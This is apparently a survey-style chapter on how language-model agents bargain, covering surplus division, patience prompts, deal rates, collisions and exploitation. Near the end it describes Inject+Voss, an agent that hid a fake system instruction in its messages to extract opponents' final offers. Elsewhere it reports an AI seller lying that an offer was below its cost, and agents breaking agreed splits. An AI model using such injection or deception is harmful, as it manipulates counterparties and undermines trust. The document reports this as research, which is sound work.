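Liang and Xu first looked at how copies of the same model divide the surplus. The buyer's share, averaged over three models per family, was 40 per cent for OpenAI, 50 per cent for Google and 70 per cent for Qwen. Within Qwen, it ranged from 53 per cent for the baseline model to 91 per cent for the flagship.

When Qwen3-Max bargains with a copy of itself, the buyer's share is 91 per cent, which could mean that the model is an excellent buyer or a very poor seller. Games between different flagship models can distinguish between these explanations. The table gives the buyer's share for every combination of buyer and seller. Most of the figures come from Liang and Xu, and the 59.1 per cent is derived from other figures they report.

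| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 33.6 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 21.0 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro, an average of 27.3 per cent. As a buyer, however, it got more from every seller than the other two models did.

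Liang and Xu also report how much the buyer's share changes when two models swap roles, which would be zero if both bargained equally well. Gemini 3 Pro got 54.3 per cent when buying from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 got 43.0 per cent when buying from Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of 11.3 points. The difference was 7.3 points between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, and 17.8 between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Averaged over both roles, Gemini 3 Pro took about 56 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 59 per cent against Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5.2 took 54 per cent against Qwen3-Max.

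Liang and Xu conclude that bargaining power is relational, depending on both the partner and the role. The table supports the claim about roles much better than the claim about partners. Suppose each model has one fixed effect on the buyer's share when it buys and another when it sells, and the share depends only on the sum of the two models' effects. This rule reproduces all nine figures to within 3 points. Some of that fit is automatic because the rule has five adjustable numbers, but it leaves little for interactions between particular models to explain.

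The choice of partners can distort an average. Liang and Xu rank Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest buyer between families, with 66.7 per cent, but half of its purchases were from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller. Qwen3-Max never had that advantage as a cross-family buyer because it could not buy from itself.

The models' reasoning gives some idea of how they reach these results. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen3-Max, when selling, tended to respond with a price slightly above its cost. An extreme opening carries little risk when the other side can refuse it and reply. In the demand game, a model that demands 90 of 100 tokens gets nothing unless its partner asks for 10 or less, so a model that does well in these negotiations could do badly there.

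### Capability, roles and the size of the surplus

Within one family, the more capable model got more. GPT-5 Mini kept 58.1 per cent when selling to a copy of itself but 47.7 per cent when selling to GPT-5.2. As a buyer, it got 41.9 per cent from its copy and 35.2 per cent from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did better partly because it held out longer as a seller, for 2.46 turns instead of 2.03. Capability predicts results less reliably between families, as Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller show.

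Buying and selling are separate skills in other games too. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six models, including a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-highest earnings as a seller but did poorly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 Mini did poorly in both roles. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both. Ríos and colleagues call such patterns dominance, meaning that a model earns more on average, not that it wins every game or has the best strategy against every opponent.

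An older Gemini model thus stood out in a different game by doing well in both roles, much as Gemini 3 Pro did. Two experiments are too few to show that this is a trait of the family, particularly as Google's three models in Liang and Xu's study each split the surplus almost evenly with copies of itself.

Whether the buyer or the seller has the advantage can also depend on how much there is to divide. Ríos and colleagues had copies of the same model bargain over surpluses from 10 to 90. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the seller earned more when the surplus was below about 50, and the buyer earned more above that. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the advantage switched at about 65.

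A habit of naming familiar prices could produce this pattern. In another of their tests, sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same round number, such as 50, and the opening price strongly predicted the final one. If a seller with costs of 40 always sells at 65, it earns 25, which is more than half of the surplus when the surplus is below 50 and less than half when it is above 50. A "buyer's share" measured at one set of costs and values may therefore not hold at another.

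### The patience written into the prompt

The patience factors in Liang and Xu's prompts had a larger effect than swapping roles. When the two agents came from different model families, the buyer got 80.6 per cent if its factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but 46.1 per cent if the seller was more patient.

The direction is what theory predicts, because an impatient player loses more by refusing an offer and should therefore accept less. In Ariel Rubinstein's classic analysis of alternating offers, which has no private information and no limit on the number of offers, a player with factor a who makes the first offer to a player with factor b gets this share:

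(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

A buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 who faces a seller with 0.4 gets 0.6/0.64, or 94 per cent, by offering first. If the seller offers first, the buyer still gets 84 per cent. Liang and Xu's benchmark, which allows for private information, gives a patient buyer 91 per cent and an impatient buyer 13 per cent. The models' shares moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to equal.

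Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share between copies. But patience, capability tier, type of demand and the order of offers together explained only 15.4 per cent of all the variation, so patience explained about 14 per cent. The developer was not one of the four factors, so the 90 per cent is not evidence that the prompt matters more than which developer made the model. In the table of flagships, replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max as the seller raises the buyer's share by 25 to 32 points, close to the 35 points gained by making the buyer rather than the seller the patient one.

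A user could also give an agent a patience factor that differs from the user's true one. Liang and Xu compared factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For users with a true factor of 0.9, all nine models earned most on average as sellers when the prompt stated that factor, but five earned more as buyers when the prompt understated it. For users with a true factor of 0.7, seven models earned most as sellers when the prompt overstated it as 0.9.

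These gains are partly luck, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. Each agent's prompt also stated both patience factors as facts. Someone who hires a bargaining agent normally can't add a sentence about that agent's patience to the other side's prompt.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books in markets that researchers re-ran dozens of times each with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This need not contradict Liang and Xu, because a patience factor changes the payoffs an agent is trying to maximise, which is a more drastic change than telling it how to negotiate.

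### Which model to send

If people can choose the model that bargains for them, the choice becomes a game. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues analyse this game for negotiations over items that the two sides value differently. They treat each model as a strategy, estimate how well each does against the others, and look for choices of model that form an equilibrium.

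If each user cares only about their share of the surplus, then among the flagship models in the table, a buyer does best with Qwen3-Max whichever model the seller uses. A seller who expects this does best with GPT-5.2, which leaves the buyer 59.1 per cent of the surplus, or perhaps Gemini 3 Pro, which leaves 61.2 per cent. The difference is too small to be sure which of the two is better for the seller.

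If each user has to pick one model and will buy and sell equally often, Gemini 3 Pro becomes the best choice against all three models, with average shares of 56 per cent against GPT-5.2, 50 against its own copy and 59 against Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max, the best buyer, becomes the worst choice. Delay might also count against it, since two copies of it took 3.75 turns to agree with each other, more than copies of any other model.

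Comparing more models could change these answers again. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a comparison of five leading models. If Yale's researchers divided the 15,000 negotiations evenly among the 25 possible combinations of buyer and seller, each combination would have 600, compared with 240 in Liang and Xu's cross-family games. The university's announcement did not name the models or specify which did best, so it cannot yet confirm or correct the ranking.

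In the repeated demand game, the best model to send may depend on which models other people send. Suppose one model always asks for 60 of 100 tokens, and another asks for 40 against that model and 50 against its own copy. If nearly everyone sends the accommodating model, the firm one does better, earning about 60 tokens per round to the other's 50. If nearly everyone sends the firm model, the accommodating one does better, earning about 40 per round, because two firm copies ask for 120 tokens between them and earn nothing. The two do equally well when a fifth of users send the firm model, and both then average 48 tokens per round. A ranking of the two would therefore depend on how many of each the experimenter included.

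## Why agreement comes late or fails

Two copies of a model that always asks for 60 of 100 tokens can't agree, because their demands add up to 120. Most failures are harder to explain, because different mistakes can lead to the same result. The table distinguishes these mistakes for a prize of 100 tokens.

| What goes wrong | Example | When the players can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands collide | Both players ask for 60 | In the next round |
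| A player holds out near an extreme | A keeps offering B 10 tokens until B walks away | In a later turn, while both are still talking |
| Nobody proposes a deal that everyone would accept | A may put one split to B and picks 80 and 20, which B refuses, though B would have accepted 60 and 40 | Only if someone may propose again |
| A player breaks an agreement | Both promise to ask for 50, then one asks for 60 | In the next round |

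Agreement comes late when a player holds out but someone gives way in time. Information about the partner can contribute to any of these failures, because a player who knows how much the other can give up may ask for more. The low demands that Affonso found also waste tokens, but they make agreement more likely.

### What the deal rate hides

A negotiation can fail even when there is a surplus to divide and neither side has made a mistake. Each side has a reason to pretend that its limit is tighter than it is. A 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, under broad conditions, self-interested players with private limits must miss some worthwhile trades.

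In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) measured how often two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra agreed on a price for an item. The copies made alternating offers, and each had a private price limit between $1,000 and $1,900. They traded in 91.8 per cent of cases where the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and in about 5 per cent where it was below.

Deng and colleagues compare this with about 74 per cent of the possible gains, the theoretical maximum that a procedure can guarantee in the worst case. One set of limits may not be the worst case, so exceeding that figure is less impressive than it sounds. A high rate of trade may also mean that the copies bluffed less than self-interested players would.

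The deal rate says even less about how well an agent bargains. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models haggle with a program whose hidden limit the researchers knew. Each model played 1,800 negotiations, and a deal was possible in two thirds of them. An agent's average share of the surplus is its deal rate multiplied by its share when it makes a deal:

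| Agent | Deal rate | Share when it made a deal | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

GLM-5.1 missed almost 5 per cent of the possible deals but still earned much more than Doubao, which missed almost none. A simple program that gives up 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer had as high a deal rate as any model, so an agent can raise its deal rate just by conceding quickly. The opponent was always a program, so these figures measure one side's skill and not how two models fail to agree with each other.

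An agreement can be worse than no deal for a party that accepts less than its own fallback. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) counts such agreements as invalid. In its experiments, five agents negotiated over a project while one of them secretly tried to prevent a deal. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of games, but its rate of invalid agreements was 67.8 per cent. With reasoning on, the two rates fell to 95.5 and 14.7 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed in 66.5 per cent of games without reasoning and 41.5 per cent with it, while its rate of invalid agreements fell from 45.9 per cent to zero.

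The software that reads the agents' replies can also miss agreements and count them as failures. In Albayaydh and Zhao's *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), free conversation at first appeared to produce far fewer deals than a fixed format for offers. After correcting the detection errors, they found that free conversation had a success rate of about 97 per cent for one model and 93.3 per cent for the other, against 100 per cent with the fixed format. With 30 trials in each condition, that is one or two fewer deals.

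### Demands that collide

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied collisions in a richer version of the demand game. Two agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a shared supply, and each needs a different mix for its private projects. They exchange up to five messages each, then submit their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, neither earns anything. Each game has four rounds.

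Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, and their purchases collided in 15.7 per cent of rounds. The rate was 6.9 per cent when both agents could earn their individual maximum at once, and 24.7 per cent when their combined earnings could reach at most half the sum of those maximums.

In the games with the most conflict, copies of the same model collided in 30.5 per cent of rounds when they could talk and in 78.2 per cent when they couldn't.

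But some pairs agreed on a split and then collided anyway. Yao, Zou and Hawkins used a language model to label the transcripts, and it found a broken agreement in 41.7 per cent of the rounds with a collision. That percentage is approximate, because the labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. In some cases, the agent that had proposed the split worked out its purchase from scratch, and its private reasoning never mentioned the proposal. In others, the agent noticed a more profitable purchase and made it. The partner sees the same broken promise in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the breach was deliberate.

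In the games with the most conflict, each of the three mixed pairs collided less often than either of its models did with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini collided in 10.6 per cent of rounds together, compared with 30.0 and 22.7 per cent with their own copies. This seems to contradict the finding by Potter and colleagues that similar models earn more. The results may differ because two players who think alike can both ask for half of a dollar, whereas in these games the best plan often required the agents to do different things.

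### Offers that stay near an extreme

In a negotiation with several turns, a greedy opening offer is a problem only if the player refuses to concede. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated over the same house. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. Each model played 100 negotiations with a copy of itself, both in ordinary language and with numerical offers only.

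People settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint, both with and without dialogue. With dialogue, the median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4o Mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 Nano. Removing dialogue changed no model's median by more than $500. With dialogue, the models took about as many turns as people, 5.0 to 6.2 compared with 5.6.

To describe how offers moved, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

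offer at turn x = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

The curve runs between d − b and d + b, and the parameter a sets how fast it moves. The paper calls d the anchor and describes it as a player's initial offer, but d is the midpoint of the curve. A buyer who climbs from $225,000 to $235,000 has an anchor of $230,000 despite opening at the extreme. The anchor was about $230,000 for both human roles and $225,000 for every model's buyer. The human figure therefore doesn't show that people opened in the middle, though the models' figure does suggest that their buyers' offers stayed low.

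Shah and colleagues then varied the two sides' bargaining power. A strong party had other options and no hurry, and a weak one had few options and little time. The median prices, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Situation | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-4o Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
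| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but three of the models' prices did not distinguish between them, and o4-mini's were higher for the weak seller. When the prompt left out the description of the house and the prices of nearby homes, GPT-4.1 Mini's median price fell to $225,000 in all six situations, so those details affected its price more than bargaining power did.

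The prompts may explain part of this. The printed prompts for these situations give the buyer a "target price" of $225,000, so a buyer who holds at that price is following instructions. They also give strong and weak sellers the same lowest acceptable price. Shah and colleagues report prices, which show who gave way, but not how often the agents failed to agree.

Deng and colleagues print some conversations in which neither side gave way enough to reach a deal. In one, a seller with a minimum of $1,000 faced a buyer with a maximum of $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500. It then refused offers of $1,000 and $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer ended the talks. In another conversation with the same limits, the seller also refused $1,050 and asked for $1,200, but the buyer stayed and eventually paid $1,100.

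The seller gave up a certain $50 gain when it refused $1,050 for the chance of a larger one. If the most it could hope for was $1,100, it needed a better than even chance of getting that price to justify the refusal. The seller didn't know the buyer's limit, so we can't call the refusal irrational just because it failed. The same tactic led to a late agreement in one conversation and an impasse in the other.

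### Good deals that nobody proposes

A vote against a deal looks like the cause of an impasse, but the fault may lie with the proposal. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested this with three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, each representing a different group. One copy requested a plan, another chose the only plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. Unless all three voted yes, each group received a fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

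| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer chose | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requester vetoed the chosen plan, under which its group would have lost nine points. The proposer's group ended with 41 points when it could probably have had 57.

Ali ran 60 such games, each with two versions of the proposer. One saw only the payoffs and a reminder that the plan needed three votes. The other also saw a count of how many groups would gain from each plan. Adding this count raised the number of mutually beneficial agreements from 6 to 31. In 26 games only the proposer with the count succeeded, and in one game only the proposer without it did.

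The voters never saw the number and made no such mistakes. Across both versions, they passed all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the requester vetoed all 83 that would have hurt its group. The requester had asked for a mutually beneficial plan in every game, so a proposer that granted the request would have offered a good plan all 60 times.

Even so, the number only raised the proposer to about the level of chance. Two of the four plans helped everyone, and the proposer with the number offered one of them in about half the games. It may have learned to pick a plan marked with a three, without taking into account how the others would vote. Without the number, the proposer did far worse than chance, probably because it favored the plan with the highest payoff for its own group.

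Each game allowed one final offer, so this result is not evidence about repeated play. In a repeated version, the proposer would see the veto in its history and have a good reason to try another plan, but Ali's experiment did not test whether Qwen would.

### Information that raises demands

Players may fail to agree because they don't know each other's limits. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested copies of ten recent models and found that whether revealing the limits helps depends on the model and the rules.

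Disclosure was most harmful in a double auction, where three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint between its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

For each pair, this works much like a demand game. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 30, for a surplus of 50. A bid of 45 claims a gain of 35 for the buyer, and an asking price of 65 claims 35 for the seller. The claims add up to 70, so there is no trade. In general, a pair trades only if

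(value − bid) + (asking price − cost) ≤ value − cost

Unlike in the demand game, nothing goes to waste if the two claim less than the surplus, because the midpoint price divides the rest.

Total gains fell for nine of the ten models when the agents knew every value and cost, rather than only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 went from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the possible gains, and Grok 4.7 went from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than two points, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model whose gains did not fall.

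The submitted prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, and these pairs could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains if they had all traded. But in all ten models, sellers who knew the exact values set their asking prices further above their costs, and in nine of the ten, buyers bid further below their values.

In two-party bargaining, disclosing the exact limits could make agreement more likely but the deals less equal. In a study by Erdogan and colleagues, a buyer and a seller exchanged two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. An equal split scored 1 and unequal splits scored lower, with a 90–10 split scoring 0.36. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate was 70 per cent when only the existence of a profitable deal was revealed and 93.3 per cent when the exact limits were disclosed, but the average score of its deals fell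 from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent and its average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

These lopsided deals are close to what theory predicts. With an even number of messages, the player who opens also makes the last offer. Neither side loses anything by waiting, so an opener who knows the other side's limit can hold out until that last offer and leave them almost nothing. In six-message talks, Grok 4.7's sellers took 98.7 per cent of the surplus when they opened and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did.

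Knowing the limits also led GPT-5.1 to hold out longer, but did not prevent agreement. In six-message talks, it used the last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations when it knew the limits, compared with 5 of 30 when it had less information. In 13 of those 17, it asked for more than it had before.

Most models did not respond this way. With six messages, full disclosure raised the average score (counting failures as zero) for seven of the ten. It also reduced collisions in the resource game of Yao, Zou and Hawkins, from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent of rounds when Qwen 3.5 Flash played GPT-5 Mini. In both cases, the agents could respond to each other before the outcome was final, unlike in the auction.

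Too little information can also prevent agreement, as one of Erdogan and colleagues' transcripts illustrates. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. On the final turn, the buyer offered 26 and the seller refused again. The false claim might have drawn a better offer earlier, but it couldn't on the last turn, and the seller gave up a profit of 3.6 by refusing.

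### Whether failure persists

A failure rate does not show whether the same pairs keep failing. If 20 per cent of rounds end without agreement, the same fifth of the pairs may fail every time, or every pair may fail in two rounds out of ten. An experimenter has to check how often a pair that fails in one round fails again in the next to tell these cases apart.

Evidence on this is thin. Affonso's published averages don't show it for the demand game, so the resource game is the closest substitute.

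Pairs of agents seem to learn modestly from collisions. Yao, Zou and Hawkins report that agents earned something in 83.3 per cent of the rounds that followed a collision, and they conclude that pairs learn from failure. That rate is close to the average for all rounds, in which agents avoided a collision 84.3 per cent of the time. But the overall average is a poor baseline, because some pairs and some games were more prone to collisions. If collisions had occurred at random within each pairing and level of conflict, agents would have avoided another collision in about 77 per cent of the rounds that followed one, which is somewhat below the actual figure.

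When the projects stayed the same, pairs almost always changed their purchases after a collision. They repeated exactly the same purchases after only 0.6 per cent of collisions, compared with 55.1 per cent of rounds without one.

When the agents couldn't talk to each other, failure was much more persistent. In the games with the most conflict, at least 71 per cent of the rounds after the first must have ended in a collision, even if every first round did. But in some of these games, one agent's memory was erased or the projects changed between rounds, so the results don't prove that a pair with a full record of earlier rounds would keep colliding.

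Remembering earlier steps may not be enough for agents to coordinate. In *DPBench* (2026), five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash competed for shared resources at the same time and deadlocked in 90 per cent of runs. The rate was 85 per cent when they could remember the last three steps and 90 per cent when they could remember the last five. Each memory condition had only 20 runs, so a sizeable benefit could have gone undetected. The agents also did not bargain over shares.

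Agents may also remember who caused a failure but not use that knowledge. In a study by Sarker and colleagues, four honest agents and one saboteur negotiated repeatedly. A deal needed four votes, so all the honest agents had to agree if the saboteur voted no. After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted the others, and only these ratings carried over to the next game. They identified the saboteur within a few games, but agreement rates rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the prompt also explained how to use the ratings.

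Mediocre agreements can last too. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins's game, some pairs avoided a collision but earned less than they could have. Pairs that kept their shared history repeated such an allocation unchanged in 40.7 per cent of cases, against 15.9 per cent when one agent's memory was erased after each round. For Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, revealing both agents' projects raised the rate of repetition from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent, though it also made collisions rarer. A poor deal that still earns something doesn't give both agents an obvious reason to change their plans, as a collision does.

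## How accommodating bargainers are exploited

An unequal split can last because the player with the smaller share still gets something, and would lose it if the two players' demands conflicted. Such a split may begin when one player lowers its demand after every failure, and its partner learns that high demands eventually succeed.

### Ten rounds against a demand of 70

Suppose A asks for 70 of 100 tokens in every round. One possible partner first asks for 50 and lowers its demand by 10 after each failure, and another always asks for 50.

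| Round | A's demand | Partner who steps down | A and partner receive | Partner who holds | A and partner receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 0 and 0 | 50 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 0 and 0 | 50 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 70 and 30 | 50 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 to 10, each | 70 | 30 | 70 and 30 | 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Total | | | 560 and 240 | | 0 and 0 |

Against the partner who steps down, A earns 60 tokens more than it would from ten even splits, and that partner earns 260 fewer. Against the partner who holds, A earns nothing until it backs down. If A asks for 50 from round three on, each player ends with 400.

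Both partners ask for 50 in round one, so A can't tell them apart until their demands differ in round two. Suppose A asks for 70 twice, then returns to 50 if its partner hasn't lowered its demand. If a fraction p of partners lower their demands, A averages 560p + 400(1 − p) tokens. This is more than the 500 it would get by always asking for 50 only if p exceeds 0.625.

Higher demands do not help A much, but they cost the partner who steps down a great deal:

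| A's constant demand | Failed rounds | A's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 60 | 1 | 540 | 360 |
| 70 | 2 | 560 | 240 |
| 80 | 3 | 560 | 140 |
| 90 | 4 | 540 | 60 |

Whether a greedy demand earns A more also depends on the length of the game and how quickly the partner gives way. If the partner has to step down k times before the demands fit, A collects (n − k)(50 + 10k) tokens over n rounds, which is more than 50n only when n is greater than 5 + k. Asking for 70 therefore earns A more than asking for 50 only in games of at least eight rounds. In a five-round game like the one Potter and colleagues used, A would earn 210 tokens instead of 250. But if the partner dropped straight from 50 to 30, A would earn 280.

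Giving way can still be the right choice. If A will never move, B does best by asking for 30 from the start, which earns B 300 tokens. But stepping down rewards A for persisting before B has found out whether A would have backed down.

Suppose B instead holds at 50 for three rounds and drops to 30 only if A is still asking for 70. If A never moves, B collects 210 tokens, 30 fewer than by stepping down. If A is only testing its partner and gives up after two failures, B collects 400 instead of 240. Holding for three rounds is therefore better if there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that A is only testing.

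### Why a model may give way

A model that looks only one move ahead gives way even faster than the partner in the example. After A demands 70 in round one, the model asks for 30 in round two, and A collects 630 tokens over the ten rounds. The model correctly predicts every time that A will ask for 70 again, which makes its mistake hard to notice.

In Huang and colleagues' ten-player game, copies of GPT-3.5 switched to safer bids after a round that earned them nothing. A player who knew this could also exploit them by deliberately causing such a round and then claiming what their safer bids left over.

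Some models may also put too much weight on reaching a deal. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated prices and quantities as suppliers and retailers. They bargained much like people but were more willing to close deals. At the extreme, an agent accepts terms worse than no deal, as the weaker models did in Liang and Xu's supply contracts.

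The published results on the repeated demand game don't show how often models give way for any of these reasons.

### Offers made to be accepted

There is better evidence that some models make generous offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that use the rules of probability to update their beliefs about the other players.

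In the game, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value, from $0.10 to $1.00, for each other colour. They take turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in all. The other two players can each accept or refuse, and if both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

Suppose the proposer values a blue chip at $0.20, another player values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. Moving five blue chips to the other player creates a total gain of $3.50. If the proposer asks for eight green chips in return, it gains $3.00 and the other player gains $0.50. If it asks for three, it gains $0.50 and the other player gains $3.00.

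The Bayesian agents proposed swaps that strongly favoured themselves. Their partners often refused, but the agents still collected 74 to 80 per cent of the greatest possible gain. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left its partners a substantial gain, and they usually accepted. People made offers closer to an even split and were refused more often. In the version with three colours, language models collected up to 62 per cent of the possible gain and people 59 per cent, even though they bargained very differently.

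Qian and colleagues put only one type of player in each group, so their experiment does not show that the models lost out to anyone. In a group of generous models, a player that gives away most of the gain when it proposes a swap receives similar gifts when the others propose. It loses only if a partner accepts its gifts and offers none. A Bayesian agent would probably be such a partner, since it assumes that others will accept any swap that leaves them a gain.

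Both language models also date from 2024. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used scenarios from an MBA negotiation course, GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of instruction. GPT-4o's cautious offers are therefore weak evidence that current models are easy to exploit.

### Knowing what the partner wants

An agent can also lose out by using its knowledge to please its partner. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty, and each agent had its own random weights for them. Neither agent, one agent or both received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and the researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

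A seller who knows that the buyer cares most about fast delivery can offer it in exchange for a higher price. But when only the seller had the summary, the seller did worse than when neither side had it, and the buyer did better. Informed agents often identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning and then made concessions without getting enough in return.

To trace this, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each new offer. The first measures movement towards what the agent thinks its partner wants:

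c = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms it mentions

Here Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a term, and d is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent thinks its partner prefers. The second number, g, is the average change on the agent's own most important terms, counted as positive when it favours the agent. If a seller who cares about price offers faster delivery and asks for more money, both c and g are positive, but if it keeps the price the same, only c is positive. The agents moved towards their partners but did not reliably pair these moves with gains of their own.

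Giving both agents the summary raised their combined score from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each agent scores 0 at its walk-away point and 1 with its ideal contract. But the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on either agent's weights. An opponent might therefore gain more from an extreme first offer than from studying its partner.

The researchers also tried a template that made each agent state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final contracts were no more efficient.

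### Pity, insults and false instructions

An opponent can also try to manipulate an agent through the messages it sends. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. It introduced NegotiationArena, a program for running negotiations between models, including haggling over a price and an ultimatum game with several turns. Agents playing against GPT-4 increased their payoffs by 20 per cent by pretending to be desperate.

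Hostility could also win a better offer. In one printed game, a player offered its partner $50 out of $100. The partner, whose prompt described it as cunning and sly, mocked the offer, and the first player raised it to $60.

Another printed game makes it less clear that the insult was the cause. GPT-4 offered an even split to GPT-3.5, which replied with a muddled proposal that broke the rules. GPT-4 pointed out the confusion and raised its offer to $60. GPT-3.5 got the same extra $10 without an insult, so GPT-4 may have been inclined to improve an offer after any reply that wasn't a clear acceptance.

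Bianchi and colleagues also report that aggressive agents could win substantially more often. This does not show that aggressive agents earn more, because the win rate excludes ties, and an ultimatum game that ends without a deal is a tie at zero. An agent that gets $60 in half of its games and reaches no deal in the rest would have a perfect win rate but average only $30 per game.

A newer tactic, prompt injection, hides instructions to the other agent inside an ordinary message. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Inject+Voss that used it in a competition. The agent sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. It assured them that it would not see the answers, then used those answers to bargain.

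### Warmth, dominance and lost deals

The largest body of evidence on bargaining style comes from the competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. People wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent then faced every other in negotiations over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. An early version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations between agents written by 253 people, and the published version covers more than 180,000.

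Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs. They then related the agents' results to warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more per deal. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could gain by trading one term for another, warm agents earned more overall because they failed to reach a deal less often.

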